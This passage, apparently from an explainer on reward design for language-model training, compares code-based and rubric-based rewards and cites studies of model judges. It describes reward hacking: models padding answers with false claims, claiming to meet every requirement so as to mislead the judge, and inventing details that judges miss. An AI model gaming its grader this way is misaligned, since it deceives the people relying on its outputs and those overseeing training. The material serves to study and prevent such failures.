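Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This is consistent with the rubrics encouraging them to add material, but the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent it. Models made all of these judgments, so this study also lacks human ratings.

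*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests varying the rubric during training so that the model can't rely on a simple template. In the study, a stronger judge that wasn't used for the reward also graded responses every 20 steps, which makes it possible to see when the reward is still rising but the quality isn't.

### What each reward leaves unmeasured

Code rewards and rubric rewards would treat the kettle responses quite differently:

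| Response | Code reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| "1, 2, 3." | Full marks | Low, if the rubric asks for an explanation |
| Clear explanation with four numbers | Zero | High, if the judge miscounts |
| Clear explanation with three numbers, one of them a made-up dose of descaler | Full marks | High, unless a criterion checks the dose |
| Poor explanation that claims to meet every requirement | Unaffected by the claim | Higher, if the claim misleads the judge |

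Hybrid grading would handle the first two rows fairly well, but the made-up dose could still go undetected. Another criterion could penalise invented details, but the model would learn to avoid only those that the judge catches. If a convincing invented detail raises the score when the judge misses it, training will reward the model for inventing details that are harder to detect.
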